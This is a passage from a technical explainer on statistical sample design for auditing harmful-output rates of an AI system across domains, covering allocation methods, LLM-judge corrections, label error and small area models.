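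*More with Less* (Tam, 2026) compared Bethel's method with the common shortcut of computing a Neyman allocation for each variable and taking the largest sample size in each stratum. The test used a synthetic population of a million people in 100 strata and ten domains, with three variables (employment, unemployment and hours worked) and CV limits of 3% nationally and 8% in every domain. The shortcut selected 68,697 people. This was far more than necessary for employment, which had a national CV of 0.3%, but the CV for unemployment was still 13.5% in the worst domain. The shortcut failed because each Neyman allocation is designed for national precision, so taking the largest doesn't ensure precision in any particular domain. Bethel's method met every limit with 91,308 people, a sample that Tam then reduces using a small area model.

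Limits on relative error require larger samples when the outcome is rare, whatever the allocation method. In a second synthetic population, of two million people, Tam lowered the unemployment rate from 1.83% to 0.5%, and the sample that Bethel's method required grew from 119,484 to 332,374, a sixth of the population.

Bethel also derives how much the minimum cost changes when one limit moves. In the running example, tightening the companionship target by 1%, from 0.5 to 0.495 points, requires about 23 more reviews, while the same change in general chat requires four more. A product team can therefore see how many reviews a tighter target would need, and a planner who is short of reviews can see which target to loosen to save the most.

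### When the minimum exceeds the budget

Barcaroli and colleagues warn that the cheapest allocation meeting a set of precision limits can exceed the budget. Here it exceeds the budget by 289 reviews. Methods that fix the cost and minimise a weighted average of the variances always produce an allocation, but the weights are arbitrary.

The simplest remedy is to loosen all six targets from 0.5 to 0.53 points, which fits the budget. Cutting the number of reviews by 11% raises the standard errors by only 6%, because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews. The choice of 0.5 points was not exact enough to make 0.53 unacceptable.

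Priority weights let the organisation protect some domains at the expense of others. Khan and Wesołowski (2018), in *Neyman-type sample allocation for domains-efficient estimation in multistage sampling*, have the planner fix the ratios between the domains' error variances and then find the smallest errors that the budget allows in those ratios. They work with relative variances, but the algebra is the same for absolute ones. Give domain i a weight κᵢ and require its variance to equal κᵢT, where T is unknown. Solving for the sample size gives

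nᵢ = NᵢSᵢ²/(κᵢNᵢT + Sᵢ²)

The planner raises T until the sample sizes add up to 2,400. If companionship and medical information each have a weight of 1 and the other four domains each have a weight of 2, the standard errors are 0.49 points in the first two and 0.69 in the rest.

Khan and Wesołowski prefer fixed ratios to minimising a weighted sum of variances because the effect of the weights is hard to foresee. For example, giving all six variances equal weight leads to unequal standard errors, such as 0.65 points for companionship and 0.33 for the coding agent.

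Power allocation makes nᵢ proportional to a power of the domain's size, Nᵢ^q. Allocation is equal when q is 0 and proportional when q is 1, and values in between are compromises. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* chooses the power numerically and finds that, under certain conditions, the result is nearly as efficient as the optimum. The table uses q = ½, which makes nᵢ proportional to the square root of domain size and which Liu and colleagues also tested. Each cell gives the number of reviews, then the standard error in percentage points.

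| Domain | Original targets | Looser targets | Priority weights | Power allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 199 (0.50) | 177 (0.53) | 103 (0.69) | 1,034 (0.22) |
| Coding agent | 80 (0.50) | 71 (0.53) | 42 (0.69) | 654 (0.17) |
| Customer support | 199 (0.50) | 177 (0.53) | 103 (0.69) | 401 (0.35) |
| Companionship | 1,142 (0.50) | 1,017 (0.53) | 1,187 (0.49) | 179 (1.27) |
| Medical information | 755 (0.50) | 673 (0.53) | 784 (0.49) | 104 (1.37) |
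| School tutoring | 314 (0.50) | 285 (0.53) | 181 (0.69) | 28 (1.86) |
| All domains | 2,689 (0.34) | 2,400 (0.36) | 2,400 (0.47) | 2,400 (0.15) |

Power allocation gives by far the most precise estimate of the overall rate, but by far the least precise estimates for the three small domains. It uses only domain sizes, and the busiest domains in this example have the lowest rates, so even a moderate power assigns them too many reviews. It suits an organisation that mainly wants the overall rate but also wants some information about each domain.

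Priority weights work as intended, but they leave the overall rate with a standard error of 0.47 points (bottom row), about as large as the rate itself. An organisation that plans to publish an overall rate should also limit that standard error before it cuts general chat to 103 reviews.

The organisation could also merge domains and report one rate for the combined group. Together, general chat, the coding agent and customer support have an anticipated rate of 0.42% and need 169 reviews instead of 478. This lowers the total to 2,380, which is within budget and keeps the original target. But the merged rate would hide problems in the smaller domains. If customer support's rate rose tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the merged rate would rise from 0.42% to 0.86%, a change of less than one standard error. A separate sample of 199 customer support transcripts would then contain about ten harmful ones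 instead of one. Merging makes sense when the same team would apply the same fix to all the merged domains. Similar anticipated rates are a weaker reason, because the audit is partly meant to check those guesses.

For a shortfall of 289 reviews, loosening the targets is the best of these remedies because it keeps all six rates and doesn't require deciding which domains matter most. It doesn't work for a plan that is far over budget. The 20% relative target needs about eleven times the available reviews, and loosening it to fit would mean a CV of about 67% in every domain. No rearrangement of direct estimates avoids this, so the organisation would have to accept a different kind of target or bring in information from outside each domain's own reviews.

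### Planning with guessed rates

All these sample sizes depend on anticipated rates, and a guess that is too low leaves a domain with too few reviews. Barcaroli and colleagues suggest taking the planning variances from a population register, an earlier survey or a small pilot sample. No register of harmful transcripts exists, so a first audit has to rely on a pilot or a guess.

Pilots for rare harms need to be large. Tam takes the planning figures from a 5% sample of the population, which in the running example would be about 159,000 transcripts. Choi and colleagues use only ten labels per group. To avoid a variance estimate of zero when all ten labels agree, they add half a case of each kind, so x cases in m labels give a planning rate of (x + ½)/(m + 1). This works well enough for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly. In the running example, however, a pilot of ten transcripts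 from each of the six domains would contain no harmful ones nearly half the time. Every domain would then get a planning rate of 4.5%, including the coding agent, whose anticipated rate is 0.2%.

A pilot of 100 transcripts per domain would use a quarter of the budget and still give noisy estimates. If companionship's true rate is 3%, reviewers will find at most one harmful transcript about 19% of the time. If they find one, a planner who uses the 1% estimate would schedule 394 reviews and end up with a standard error of 0.86 points. Reviewers will find five or more about 18% of the time, and the planner would then schedule more than 1,800 reviews.

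*On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2024) shows that acting on such estimates can be worse than ignoring them. In the experiments it considers, a researcher uses a pilot to decide how many people to put in the treatment and control groups. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation does worse than an even split whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.23. The problem is worse when outcomes have heavy tails, meaning they are usually ordinary and occasionally extreme. Rare harms have unusually heavy tails. Kurtosis, the usual measure, is about 31 for a yes-or-no label with a 3% rate, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

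The usual defence against noisy estimates is to move the allocation only part of the way towards the split they imply. Cai and Rafi test rules that pull the allocation back towards an even split. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. An audit planner could likewise keep the anticipated rate unless the pilot clearly contradicts it. For example, if the true rate in companionship were 3%, a pilot of 100 transcripts would have only about a 1% chance of containing eight or more harmful ones.

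Pilot reviews are also hard to reuse. When the pilot's results determine the size of the main sample, simply averaging all the labels can bias the estimate. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot transcripts as known and applying the main sample's rate only to the transcripts outside the pilot. If x of the m pilot transcripts are harmful and the main sample's rate is p̂₂, the estimate is

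(x + (N − m)p̂₂)/N

This is unbiased, but the pilot gets a weight of only m/N. In companionship, 100 pilot reviews would get 0.17% of the weight in the estimate, so in practice the organisation would have used them only for planning. After its first round, a monthly audit can use last month's labels as this month's pilot at no extra cost.

### Several transcripts from one user

Auditors might prefer to sample users and read several transcripts from each, especially in companionship, where a harmful pattern may emerge only over several conversations. Because labels from the same user tend to be correlated, the required number of transcripts is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of transcripts per user and ρ is the correlation between their labels. With five transcripts per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8.

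At that value, 2,400 reviews give about as much precision as 1,333 independent ones. If auditors sampled this way in all six domains, meeting the original targets would take 4,689 reviews, nearly twice the budget. Reading two transcripts per user would reduce the design effect to 1.2. When a sample drawn this way has to shrink, Tam recommends dropping whole clusters and keeping the number of units per cluster fixed, which leaves the design effect roughly unchanged. In an audit, this means sampling fewer users and reading the same number of transcripts from each. But a planner who can choose the number of transcripts per user gets more precision from each review by reading fewer per user.

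National statistical offices accept this loss because visiting several households in one town reduces travel, as Barcaroli and colleagues explain. Auditors reading logs don't travel, so they should draw transcripts individually from the whole domain unless reviewers need a user's history to judge a transcript. Some users will still appear more than once, particularly in school tutoring, where the sample covers a fifth of the log. These repeats don't require a design effect when the aim is to estimate the rate in that month's log, because the variance formula for a simple random sample holds however similar one user's transcripts are.

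## Using an automated judge to reduce the human reviews needed

An automated judge can add information beyond each domain's own reviews, but it makes errors, so the estimate must still rest on human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, contrasts this approach with the common practice of checking that the judge agrees with experts on a convenience sample, then discarding the expert ratings and relying on the judge alone.

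The organisation can use an automated judge for both estimation and sampling. For estimation, it takes the judge's average over the whole domain and corrects it using the errors that reviewers find in a random sample. For sampling, it has reviewers read a larger, known share of flagged transcripts than of the rest, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

### Correcting the judge's average

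Let Y be the reviewer's label for a transcript and J the judge's, each 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The judge's average over the whole domain, J̄, is known. Reviewers read n transcripts drawn at random, and in that sample the average labels are ȳ and j̄. The gap between them estimates how far the judge's average is from the true rate, so the corrected estimate is

J̄ + (ȳ − j̄)

Survey statisticians call this the difference estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers have used it since 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the average gap in a random sample equals the overall average gap in expectation.

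A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier than using no judge. Suppose that in general chat, where 0.5% of transcripts are harmful, the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 1.445% of all transcripts, and fewer than a third of the flags are correct. The variance of the gap Y − J is about twice the variance of Y. Reaching a standard error of 0.5 percentage points would take 414 reviews with this correction, compared with 199 for the direct estimate.

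The remedy is to apply only part of the correction:

ȳ + b(J̄ − j̄)

Setting b to 0 gives the direct estimate and setting it to 1 gives the difference estimator. Any value chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. In a large domain the variance is

(σ_Y² − 2b·cov(Y, J) + b²σ_J²)/n

where σ_Y² and σ_J² are the variances of a single human and judge label. This is smallest when b = cov(Y, J)/σ_J², and substituting that value leaves

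σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)/n

where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. Tuned correction therefore multiplies the required number of reviews by 1 − ρ².

For a judge that catches a share r of the harm, wrongly flags a share f of harmless transcripts and flags a share q overall,

ρ² = (r − f)² × p(1−p)/(q(1−q))

In general chat this is 0.89² × 0.004975/0.01424, or about 0.28, so the 199 reviews fall only to about 144. The reduction is this small because the judge's false positives outnumber its correct flags, even though it catches nine in ten harmful transcripts. If it caught every harmful transcript but still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the audit would need 133 reviews. If it kept its 90% catch rate but wrongly flagged only 0.1%, the audit would need 53.

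The best b here is 0.31, and any value between 0 and 0.62 is better than ignoring the judge. But 144 random reviews would include only about two flagged transcripts, which is too few to estimate b. The planner should take b from an earlier round and err towards zero.

The judge can label a random sample of the 2 million general chat transcripts instead of all of them. Kim derives the number of human reviews needed for any number of judge labels and shows that it levels off at n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the number needed without a judge. By that formula, labeling 2,000 transcripts would reduce the human reviews needed to 148, almost as few as labeling all 2 million would.

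### Reviewing flagged transcripts more often

Flagged and unflagged transcripts can also serve as two strata within the domain. The judge's labels give the share of traffic in each, W₁ for flagged and W₀ for unflagged, and reviewers estimate the harmful rate in each from separate random samples. The domain's estimate is

W₁ȳ₁ + W₀ȳ₀

If reviewers read both strata in proportion to their size, the variance is the same as with tuned correction, and the audit again needs 144 reviews. Reading flagged transcripts at a much higher rate reduces the number of reviews further. In general chat, about 31% of flagged transcripts are harmful, compared with 0.05% of unflagged ones. With Neyman allocation, the audit needs only 34 reviews for a standard error of 0.5 points, 8 of flagged transcripts and 26 of unflagged ones.

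That figure is unsafe to rely on because it depends on a guess about how much harm the judge misses. The planner assumed that almost none of the unflagged traffic, which is 98.6% of the total, is harmful, so it assigned only 26 reviews there, too few to check that assumption. Even if all 26 find no harm, the organisation can only rule out, with 95% confidence, a harmful rate above 10.9% in the unflagged traffic.

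Suppose the judge misses as much harm as it catches, so that the true rate is 0.9%. In 89% of audits, reviewers would find none of the missed harm. The audit would then report a rate of about 0.45%, with a calculated standard error of about 0.24 points, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. In the other 11% of audits, each missed case the reviewers found would add 3.8 points to the estimate. The real standard error over repeated samples would be 1.3 points.

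The number of reviews needed under the best split depends heavily on the catch rate. The table keeps the true rate at 0.5% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

| Share of harm the judge catches | Tuned correction: reviews | Best split by flag: reviews | Of which unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 144 | 34 | 26 |
| 70% | 164 | 79 | 68 |
| 50% | 180 | 120 | 109 |

A planner who believes the judge catches 90% but prepares for 50% would budget for 120 reviews, 79 fewer than the direct estimate needs. If the judge does catch 90%, the standard error is 0.29 points, well within the target. If it catches only 50% and the true rate is 0.9%, the standard error is 0.67 points instead of 1.3.

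Judges that give a risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag raise the same problem, because the planner must decide how steeply the chance of review should rise with the score. Dobi and colleagues, whose production system at Pinterest samples this way, simulated 10,000 draws from a synthetic population in which 0.5% of items broke the policy. When the chance of selection rose in proportion to the score, the 95% interval was about 46% narrower than when the sampling ignored the score. When it rose with the fourth power of the score, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as under the proportional rule because the few low-scoring violations in the sample carried very large weights. The formula also adds a small constant to every score so that no item has a zero chance of selection.

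### Whether the two uses add up

Correction and stratified sampling both use the judge's output, so the reductions in human review they provide overlap. If that output is a yes-or-no flag, correction provides no further reduction once reviewers sample the flagged and unflagged strata separately. Every transcript in a stratum then has the same judge label, so the correction has nothing to adjust.

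Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the overlap for graded scores. They took four collections in which people had labelled every item, hid the labels, let each method use a quarter of them, and compared its estimate with the average of all the human labels. Three of the collections record which of two responses people preferred. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supports each answer.

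Sorting items into ten bins by score and sampling each bin in proportion to its size gave most of the benefit. Without the bins, the mean squared error on the preference data was 7% to 62% higher. After binning, the best possible linear correction, with coefficients calculated from the complete human labels, reduced the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. An auditor would have to estimate those coefficients, and the noise in the estimates can outweigh the gain. When Liu and colleagues fitted a separate coefficient in every bin of the preference data, the error rose by 2.7% to 8.6%.

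Changing how many labels each bin received had much larger effects. The tested rule gave more labels to bins where the scores implied uncertain outcomes. Across the 19 systems, it changed the error by anything from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were almost exactly 1, implying that nearly every answer was supported, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that bin. An overconfident judge does the same damage in an audit when it rates a harmful transcript as almost certainly harmless.

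A paid pilot can show where the judge is overconfident, but it does not reliably fix the problem. For all 19 systems, quotas based only on pilot results did worse than quotas based only on scores. Averaging the two sets of quotas did better than scores alone for 17 of the systems, but nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, averaging helped in only one of eight comparisons. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bins and a weighted human average, and using more elaborate methods only when evidence supports them.

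Their outcomes were much more common than harm usually is in an audit. When harm is rare, unequal sampling can reduce the number of reviews needed by more, as in the drop from 144 to 34, but it leaves fewer reviewed cases in which to spot a mistake.

### Fitting the chance of review to the judge's uncertainty

*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) combines both uses of a judge in one procedure. A model predicts the probability f that each item's label is positive, and each item has its own chance π of human review. If a person reviews the item, the procedure adds (Y − f)/π to the prediction. Averaging over all items gives an unbiased estimate, and a tuned weight on f plays the same role as b.

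Earlier methods made an item's chance of review, π, proportional to the model's uncertainty, which is greatest when f is one half. OPAL instead fits a smooth curve that converts uncertainty into π, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance subject to a limit on the expected number of reviews. This limit holds only on average, so a particular draw may select more items than reviewers have time for. Because the curve is smooth, a single wrong uncertainty score can't push one item's chance of review to an extreme.

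The largest of the four real datasets, chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, was used to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients above and below age 40. With human labels for 10% to 20% of the patients, OPAL was as precise as a plain random sample nearly three times as large. On 932 breast cancer cases with a weaker model, sampling in proportion to uncertainty did no better than a plain random sample of the same size, while OPAL still did better.

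Part of the gain on the X-rays probably has little to do with the model. Only about a fifth of the patients were under 40, so a plain random sample contained few of them, which limited the precision of the comparison between the two age groups. An audit that already sets a sample size for each domain already has this part of the gain. The condition was also common, affecting a third of the patients.

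Ma and Candès tested OPAL with true and estimated uncertainties in simulations where one group was four times as large as the other. With 2,000 labels, OPAL matched a plain random sample of 3,500 when given the true uncertainties and one of 2,750 when it had to estimate them. With estimated uncertainties, the older proportional rule did worse than using no predictions. The smooth curve limits the damage from noisy scores, but it can't detect a type of harm that the judge confidently overlooks everywhere. OPAL also optimises one quantity at a time, and Ma and Candès leave planning for several estimates jointly to future work, so an auditor with six domains would have to run it separately in each.

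### A judge's quality varies between domains

If the judge from the general chat example had the same error rates in all six domains, it would still be more useful in some domains than in others, because ρ² depends on the harmful-output rate. The table shows the judge's uncorrected average and the number of human reviews needed for a standard error of 0.5 points, with the finite-population correction.

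| Domain | True rate | Judge's average | ρ² | Direct reviews | Reviews with tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.5% | 1.45% | 0.28 | 199 | 144 |
| Coding agent | 0.2% | 1.18% | 0.14 | 80 | 69 |
| Customer support | 0.5% | 1.45% | 0.28 | 199 | 144 |
| Companionship | 3% | 3.67% | 0.65 | 1,142 | 403 |
| Medical information | 2% | 2.78% | 0.57 | 755 | 329 |
| School tutoring | 1% | 1.89% | 0.42 | 314 | 199 |
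| All domains | 0.48% | 1.43% | 0.27 | 2,689 | 1,288 |

The total number of human reviews needed falls by more than half, to well under the budget of 2,400. Most of the reduction comes from companionship and medical information, where harm is common enough that the judge's correct flags outnumber its false ones.

The overall ρ² of 0.27 would be a poor guide to any of this. Applied to companionship, it would suggest about 850 reviews before the finite-population correction, when about 405 are enough. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, make the correction separately within each group for this reason. They show that precision improves by a factor of

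1/(1 − (1−π)R²)

where R² is the group's own squared correlation between human labels and the best combination of cheap signals, and π is the share of items that people label. When π is tiny, this is the same 1/(1 − ρ²) as before. Across eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning, the improvement in precision ranged from 2.73 to 11.03 times. Those tests scored right and wrong answers, and an auditor looking for rare harm should expect much less.

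The error rates will probably differ between domains too. A judge may detect dangerous medical advice more easily than a companion that gradually isolates its user. If, in companionship, it caught only half of the harmful transcripts and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones, ρ² would drop to 0.15 and the domain would need 971 reviews instead of 403.

Kim works out how to divide reviews between two strata when the judge is better in one of them. In the example, each stratum has 500 items, and the squared correlation is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The goal is to match the precision of 200 human reviews without a judge. The design that needs the fewest reviews has 33 in the first stratum and 61 in the second, 94 in total. A design with 150 in the first and 45 in the second gives the same precision but takes 195 reviews.

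The gap between 94 and 195 reviews overstates what careful allocation can save, because few planners would send most of their reviews to the stratum where the judge is reliable. Reviewing the same share of each stratum would take about 101 reviews, seven more than the best design. Kim's comparison with equal shares finds savings of up to 12.9% when the squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.1, and just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. The calculation also assumes that human labels vary equally in both strata and that only the overall average matters. When every domain has its own target, each needs its direct sample size multiplied by its own 1 − ρ².

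Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate the correlation, which leaves the audit with too few reviews, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The organisation has no measured correlation for any domain before the first round, so it can use the direct allocation for that round, with the looser target of 0.53 points. It can record the judge's label beside each human label and use the results to plan the next round.

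Even then, the reviews will provide information about the judge mainly in domains where harm is common. The 1,017 companionship reviews should include about 30 harmful transcripts. If the judge catches 90% of harmful transcripts, that is enough to estimate its catch rate with a standard error of about 5 points. The 71 coding agent reviews will probably include none. The judge's averages can still help in such domains as covariates in a small area model, which uses data from the domains where reviewers found more harm to improve estimates for the others.

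### Label error and the Rogan–Gladen correction

An organisation that skips human correction and publishes the judge's average will report too much harm wherever harm is rare. The judge's average has the expected value

q = rp + f(1−p)

When the true harm rate p is small, almost every transcript is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can substantially inflate the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%. The measured rate is then nearly double the true rate if the judge catches all the harm, and about 90% too high if it catches 90%. Missed harm matters less, because missing a given share of the harm lowers the measured rate by at most that share.

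The errors also hide differences between domains. In the running example, the true rate in companionship is 15 times the coding agent's, but the judge's averages differ by a factor of only about three. If the coding agent's true rate doubled to 0.4%, the judge's average would rise from 1.18% to 1.36%, an increase that is easy to dismiss.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

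p = (q − f)/(r − f)

In general chat, the correction gives (0.01445 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.5%, which is the true rate. The correction is exact when r and f are known, but in practice reviewers have to estimate them. Small errors in f change the corrected rate a lot because f makes up more than two thirds of q. If reviewers estimated f from 500 harmless transcripts, the estimate would be high enough to make the corrected rate negative about 13% of the time.

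With judge labels on the whole domain, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p² × r(1−r)/m₁ + (1−p)² × f(1−f)/m₀]/(r − f)²

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts that reviewers have read. If these come from a random sample of general chat, a standard error of 0.5 points takes about 520 reviews. Using the same reviews to estimate the rate directly would take 199, and tuned correction would take 144.

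Lee and colleagues identify when a judge with this correction is more precise than human review alone. The judge must be accurate and the rate must not be too close to 0 or 1, which is a problem for audits of rare harm. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

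The Rogan–Gladen correction is most useful when the human labels come from somewhere other than the traffic under audit. It assumes only that the judge's error rates, given the true label, are the same in both places. The harmful-output rates can differ. Suppose the organisation measures the judge's errors in companionship and uses them to correct the estimate for general chat. The difference estimator would subtract companionship's average excess of 0.67 points and report 0.78% instead of 0.5%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly report 0.5% if r and f are the same in both domains. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the true rate was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

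It is doubtful that r and f carry over from companionship to coding, and checking requires human labels from both domains. An organisation with a random sample of human reviews from the domain it is estimating should therefore prefer tuned correction, which does not assume that r and f carry over. Rogan–Gladen is a fallback for periods or domains without fresh human reviews.

In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to stabilise the judge's estimated error rates when human labels are few. They estimate the failure rate jointly with r and f, and restrict r and f to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This adds some bias but reduces variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't use strata, and a version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced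 it by up to about 30%. When harm is rare, the ranges are too wide to help much. If reviewers found one harmful transcript and the judge had flagged it, the method would restrict r only to between 35% and 94%.

### Errors in the human labels

All these corrections bring the estimate closer to what the reviewers would have said, including their mistakes. A reviewer who wrongly labels 0.5% of harmless transcripts would double the estimated rate in general chat. Comparing a judge's labels with the same reviewer's cannot reveal this error, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the reviewer will appear more accurate than it is.

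Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with the majority vote of three, scoring both against labels settled by policy experts. In two policy areas, the majority vote lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points and the share of violations missed by 3.3 and 2.8 points. Test sets of this kind often contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, so a reviewer's false-positive rate in a random sample is probably lower. But even a tenth of the reduction in false-positive rate would be large compared with the coding agent's rate of 0.2%.

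If reviewers read every transcript twice, 2,400 readings would cover only 1,200 transcripts, and the standard error in every domain would grow by 41%, from 0.53 to 0.75 points. With three readings each, they would cover 800 transcripts, and the standard error would be 0.92 points. For companionship, the extra readings are not worth this loss of precision, because a half-point labelling error is small compared with a 3% rate.

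A plan that requires fewer reviews is to give a second reading to every transcript that the first reviewer labels harmful and to a random tenth of the rest. In the 2,400-review plan, about 49 transcripts would be harmful and the random tenth would add 235, for a total of 12% more reviews. Fitting these second readings into the same budget would raise the standard errors by about 6%. Rereading the transcripts labeled harmful removes most false positives, which distort rare rates the most. The random tenth shows roughly how much harm the first reviewers missed, but any correction for misses would be noisy because each miss found represents ten transcripts.

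## How small area models borrow information across domains

Under the 2,400-review plan, reviewers will find no harm in the coding agent's 71 transcripts about 87% of the time, but the other five domains supply 2,329 more labels. A small area model uses all 2,400 labels to estimate how harmful-output rates relate to something the organisation knows about every domain, such as how often the judge flags its transcripts. It also estimates how far individual domains depart from that relationship. Each domain's estimate then combines its own audit result with the rate that the relationship predicts.

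### The Fay–Herriot model

The standard version dates from 1979, when Fay and Herriot estimated income per head in US places with fewer than 1,000 residents. Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, list the information they borrowed: tax returns, housing data and the income of the surrounding county. For domain i, let yᵢ be the direct estimate, pᵢ the true rate and zᵢ a covariate, which is a known characteristic of the domain. The model has two lines:

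yᵢ = pᵢ + eᵢ

pᵢ = β₀ + β₁zᵢ + uᵢ

In the first line, the direct estimate equals the true rate plus a sampling error eᵢ, whose variance, ψᵢ, is the square of the standard error. In the second, the true rate equals a prediction from the covariate plus a random effect uᵢ. The standard deviation of these effects is the between-domain spread, σ. The analyst treats each ψᵢ as known and estimates β₀, β₁ and σ from all the domains together.

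Suppose for now that β₀, β₁ and σ are known. The domain then has two estimates of its rate, the direct one with error e and the prediction with error −u. Giving the direct estimate a weight γ and the prediction 1−γ produces a combined error of γe − (1−γ)u. Since e and u are independent, the mean squared error (MSE) is

γ²ψ + (1−γ)²σ²

This is smallest when γψ = (1−γ)σ², which gives the shrinkage weight

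γ = σ²/(σ²+ψ)

With that weight, the MSE is γψ. A domain with many reviews has a small ψ, so γ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the domain's own data. When a domain has few reviews, γ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the prediction.

σ depends on the covariate. The six anticipated rates have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so σ is about 1.1 for a model that predicts the same rate everywhere. If the judge had identical error rates in every domain, its average would be an exact straight-line function of the true rate, and σ would be zero. If instead its false-positive rate varies between domains with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, its averages predict the true rates with a typical error of 0.5 points, so σ is 0.5.

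Medical information can now be worked by hand. The plan gives it 673 reviews and a standard error of 0.53 points, so ψ is 0.281 and γ is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.281), or 0.47. If reviewers find 17 harmful transcripts, the direct estimate is 2.53%. If the judge's average implies a rate of 1.90%, the combined estimate is

0.47 × 2.53 + 0.53 × 1.90 ≈ 2.20%

Its root MSE is the square root of 0.47 × 0.281, or 0.36 points. A direct estimate would need about 1,380 reviews to be that precise. With only 50 reviews, γ would fall to 0.06 and the root MSE would rise to 0.49. The root MSE cannot exceed σ, because the prediction alone has an error of that size.

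### What it costs to estimate the model

In practice the analyst has to estimate the regression line and σ from the same noisy data, and both steps add error. Datta and Ghosh give the usual approximation, which has three parts:

MSE ≈ γψ + (1−γ)²V + ψ²Var(σ̂²)/(σ²+ψ)³

V is the variance of the estimated regression prediction and σ̂² is the estimate of σ². The leading term, γψ, remains however well the analyst knows the model. The middle term is the error added by estimating the regression. The last term is the error added by estimating σ², since a wrong value puts the wrong weights on the direct estimate and the prediction.

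When every domain has the same ψ, Datta and Ghosh derive an exact result for one standard way of estimating the weights. It applies to the 2,400-review plan, which gives all six domains a standard error of 0.53. With D domains and k regression coefficients, the average MSE is

ψ × [1 − (1−γ)(D−k−2)/D]

If the model were known, the fraction (D−k−2)/D would be 1 and the MSE would be γψ. Estimating the model keeps only this fraction of the gain that a known model would give. Each estimated coefficient lowers the fraction by 1/D, and estimating σ lowers it by 2/D. With six domains, an intercept and one covariate, a third of the gain remains. The table holds ψ and σ fixed and varies the number of domains.

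| Number of domains | Share of ideal gain kept | Root MSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 0.48 |
| 12 | 67% | 0.43 |
| 30 | 87% | 0.39 |
| 60 | 93% | 0.38 |
| Model known exactly | 100% | 0.36 |

In the running example, the model lowers the typical error from 0.53 to 0.48 points, the same reduction that about 21% more reviews would give. With two covariates, the model would achieve one sixth of the ideal gain, and with three it would achieve none, unless the added covariates reduced σ enough to compensate.

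The gain is also uneven, and it is smallest in companionship, the domain with the highest anticipated rate. Companionship has by far the highest judge average, so the regression line at that end depends mostly on companionship's own estimate, and the prediction adds little independent information. If the judge averages are spread out as in the running example, the root MSE is 0.51 in companionship and 0.47 in school tutoring, whose judge average is near the middle of the range.

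Datta and Ghosh's own example shows the same effect. It models the median income of four-person families in 15 southeastern US states with one covariate, an updated census figure. In a version with equal sampling variances, the model's estimated MSE is 62% below the direct estimate's in Delaware but only 21% below it in Maryland, where the covariate is highest. The part of the MSE due to estimating the regression is about seven times as large in Maryland as in Delaware. In Delaware, that part is smaller than the part due to estimating the variance of the random effects.

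### When the estimate of σ is zero

Fay and Herriot estimate σ from the gaps between the direct estimates and the regression line. They square each gap, divide it by σ²+ψ, and find the σ² that makes the results add up to D−k. When the gaps are smaller than sampling error alone would usually produce, no positive σ² solves the equation, and the method sets σ to zero.

If the true σ is 0.5 and the errors are normal, about 29% of audits with six domains will produce an estimate of zero for σ, compared with about 2% of audits with 30 domains.

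If σ is estimated as zero, γ is zero in every domain, including companionship with its 1,017 reviews. All six estimates then lie exactly on the regression line, even where a domain's own data depart from it. The leading term of the MSE also becomes zero. An analyst who sets σ = 0 in the first two terms of the formula and ignores the third would report a root MSE of 0.22 points for school tutoring, about half the real figure.

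Datta and Ghosh warn that even MSE estimators with a correction for the third part perform poorly when the estimate of σ is zero or far too low. They favour a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior distribution for σ and averages over the values that are plausible given the data. Some of those values are well above zero, so the reported error stays realistic. The US Census Bureau uses this approach for its small area income and poverty estimates.

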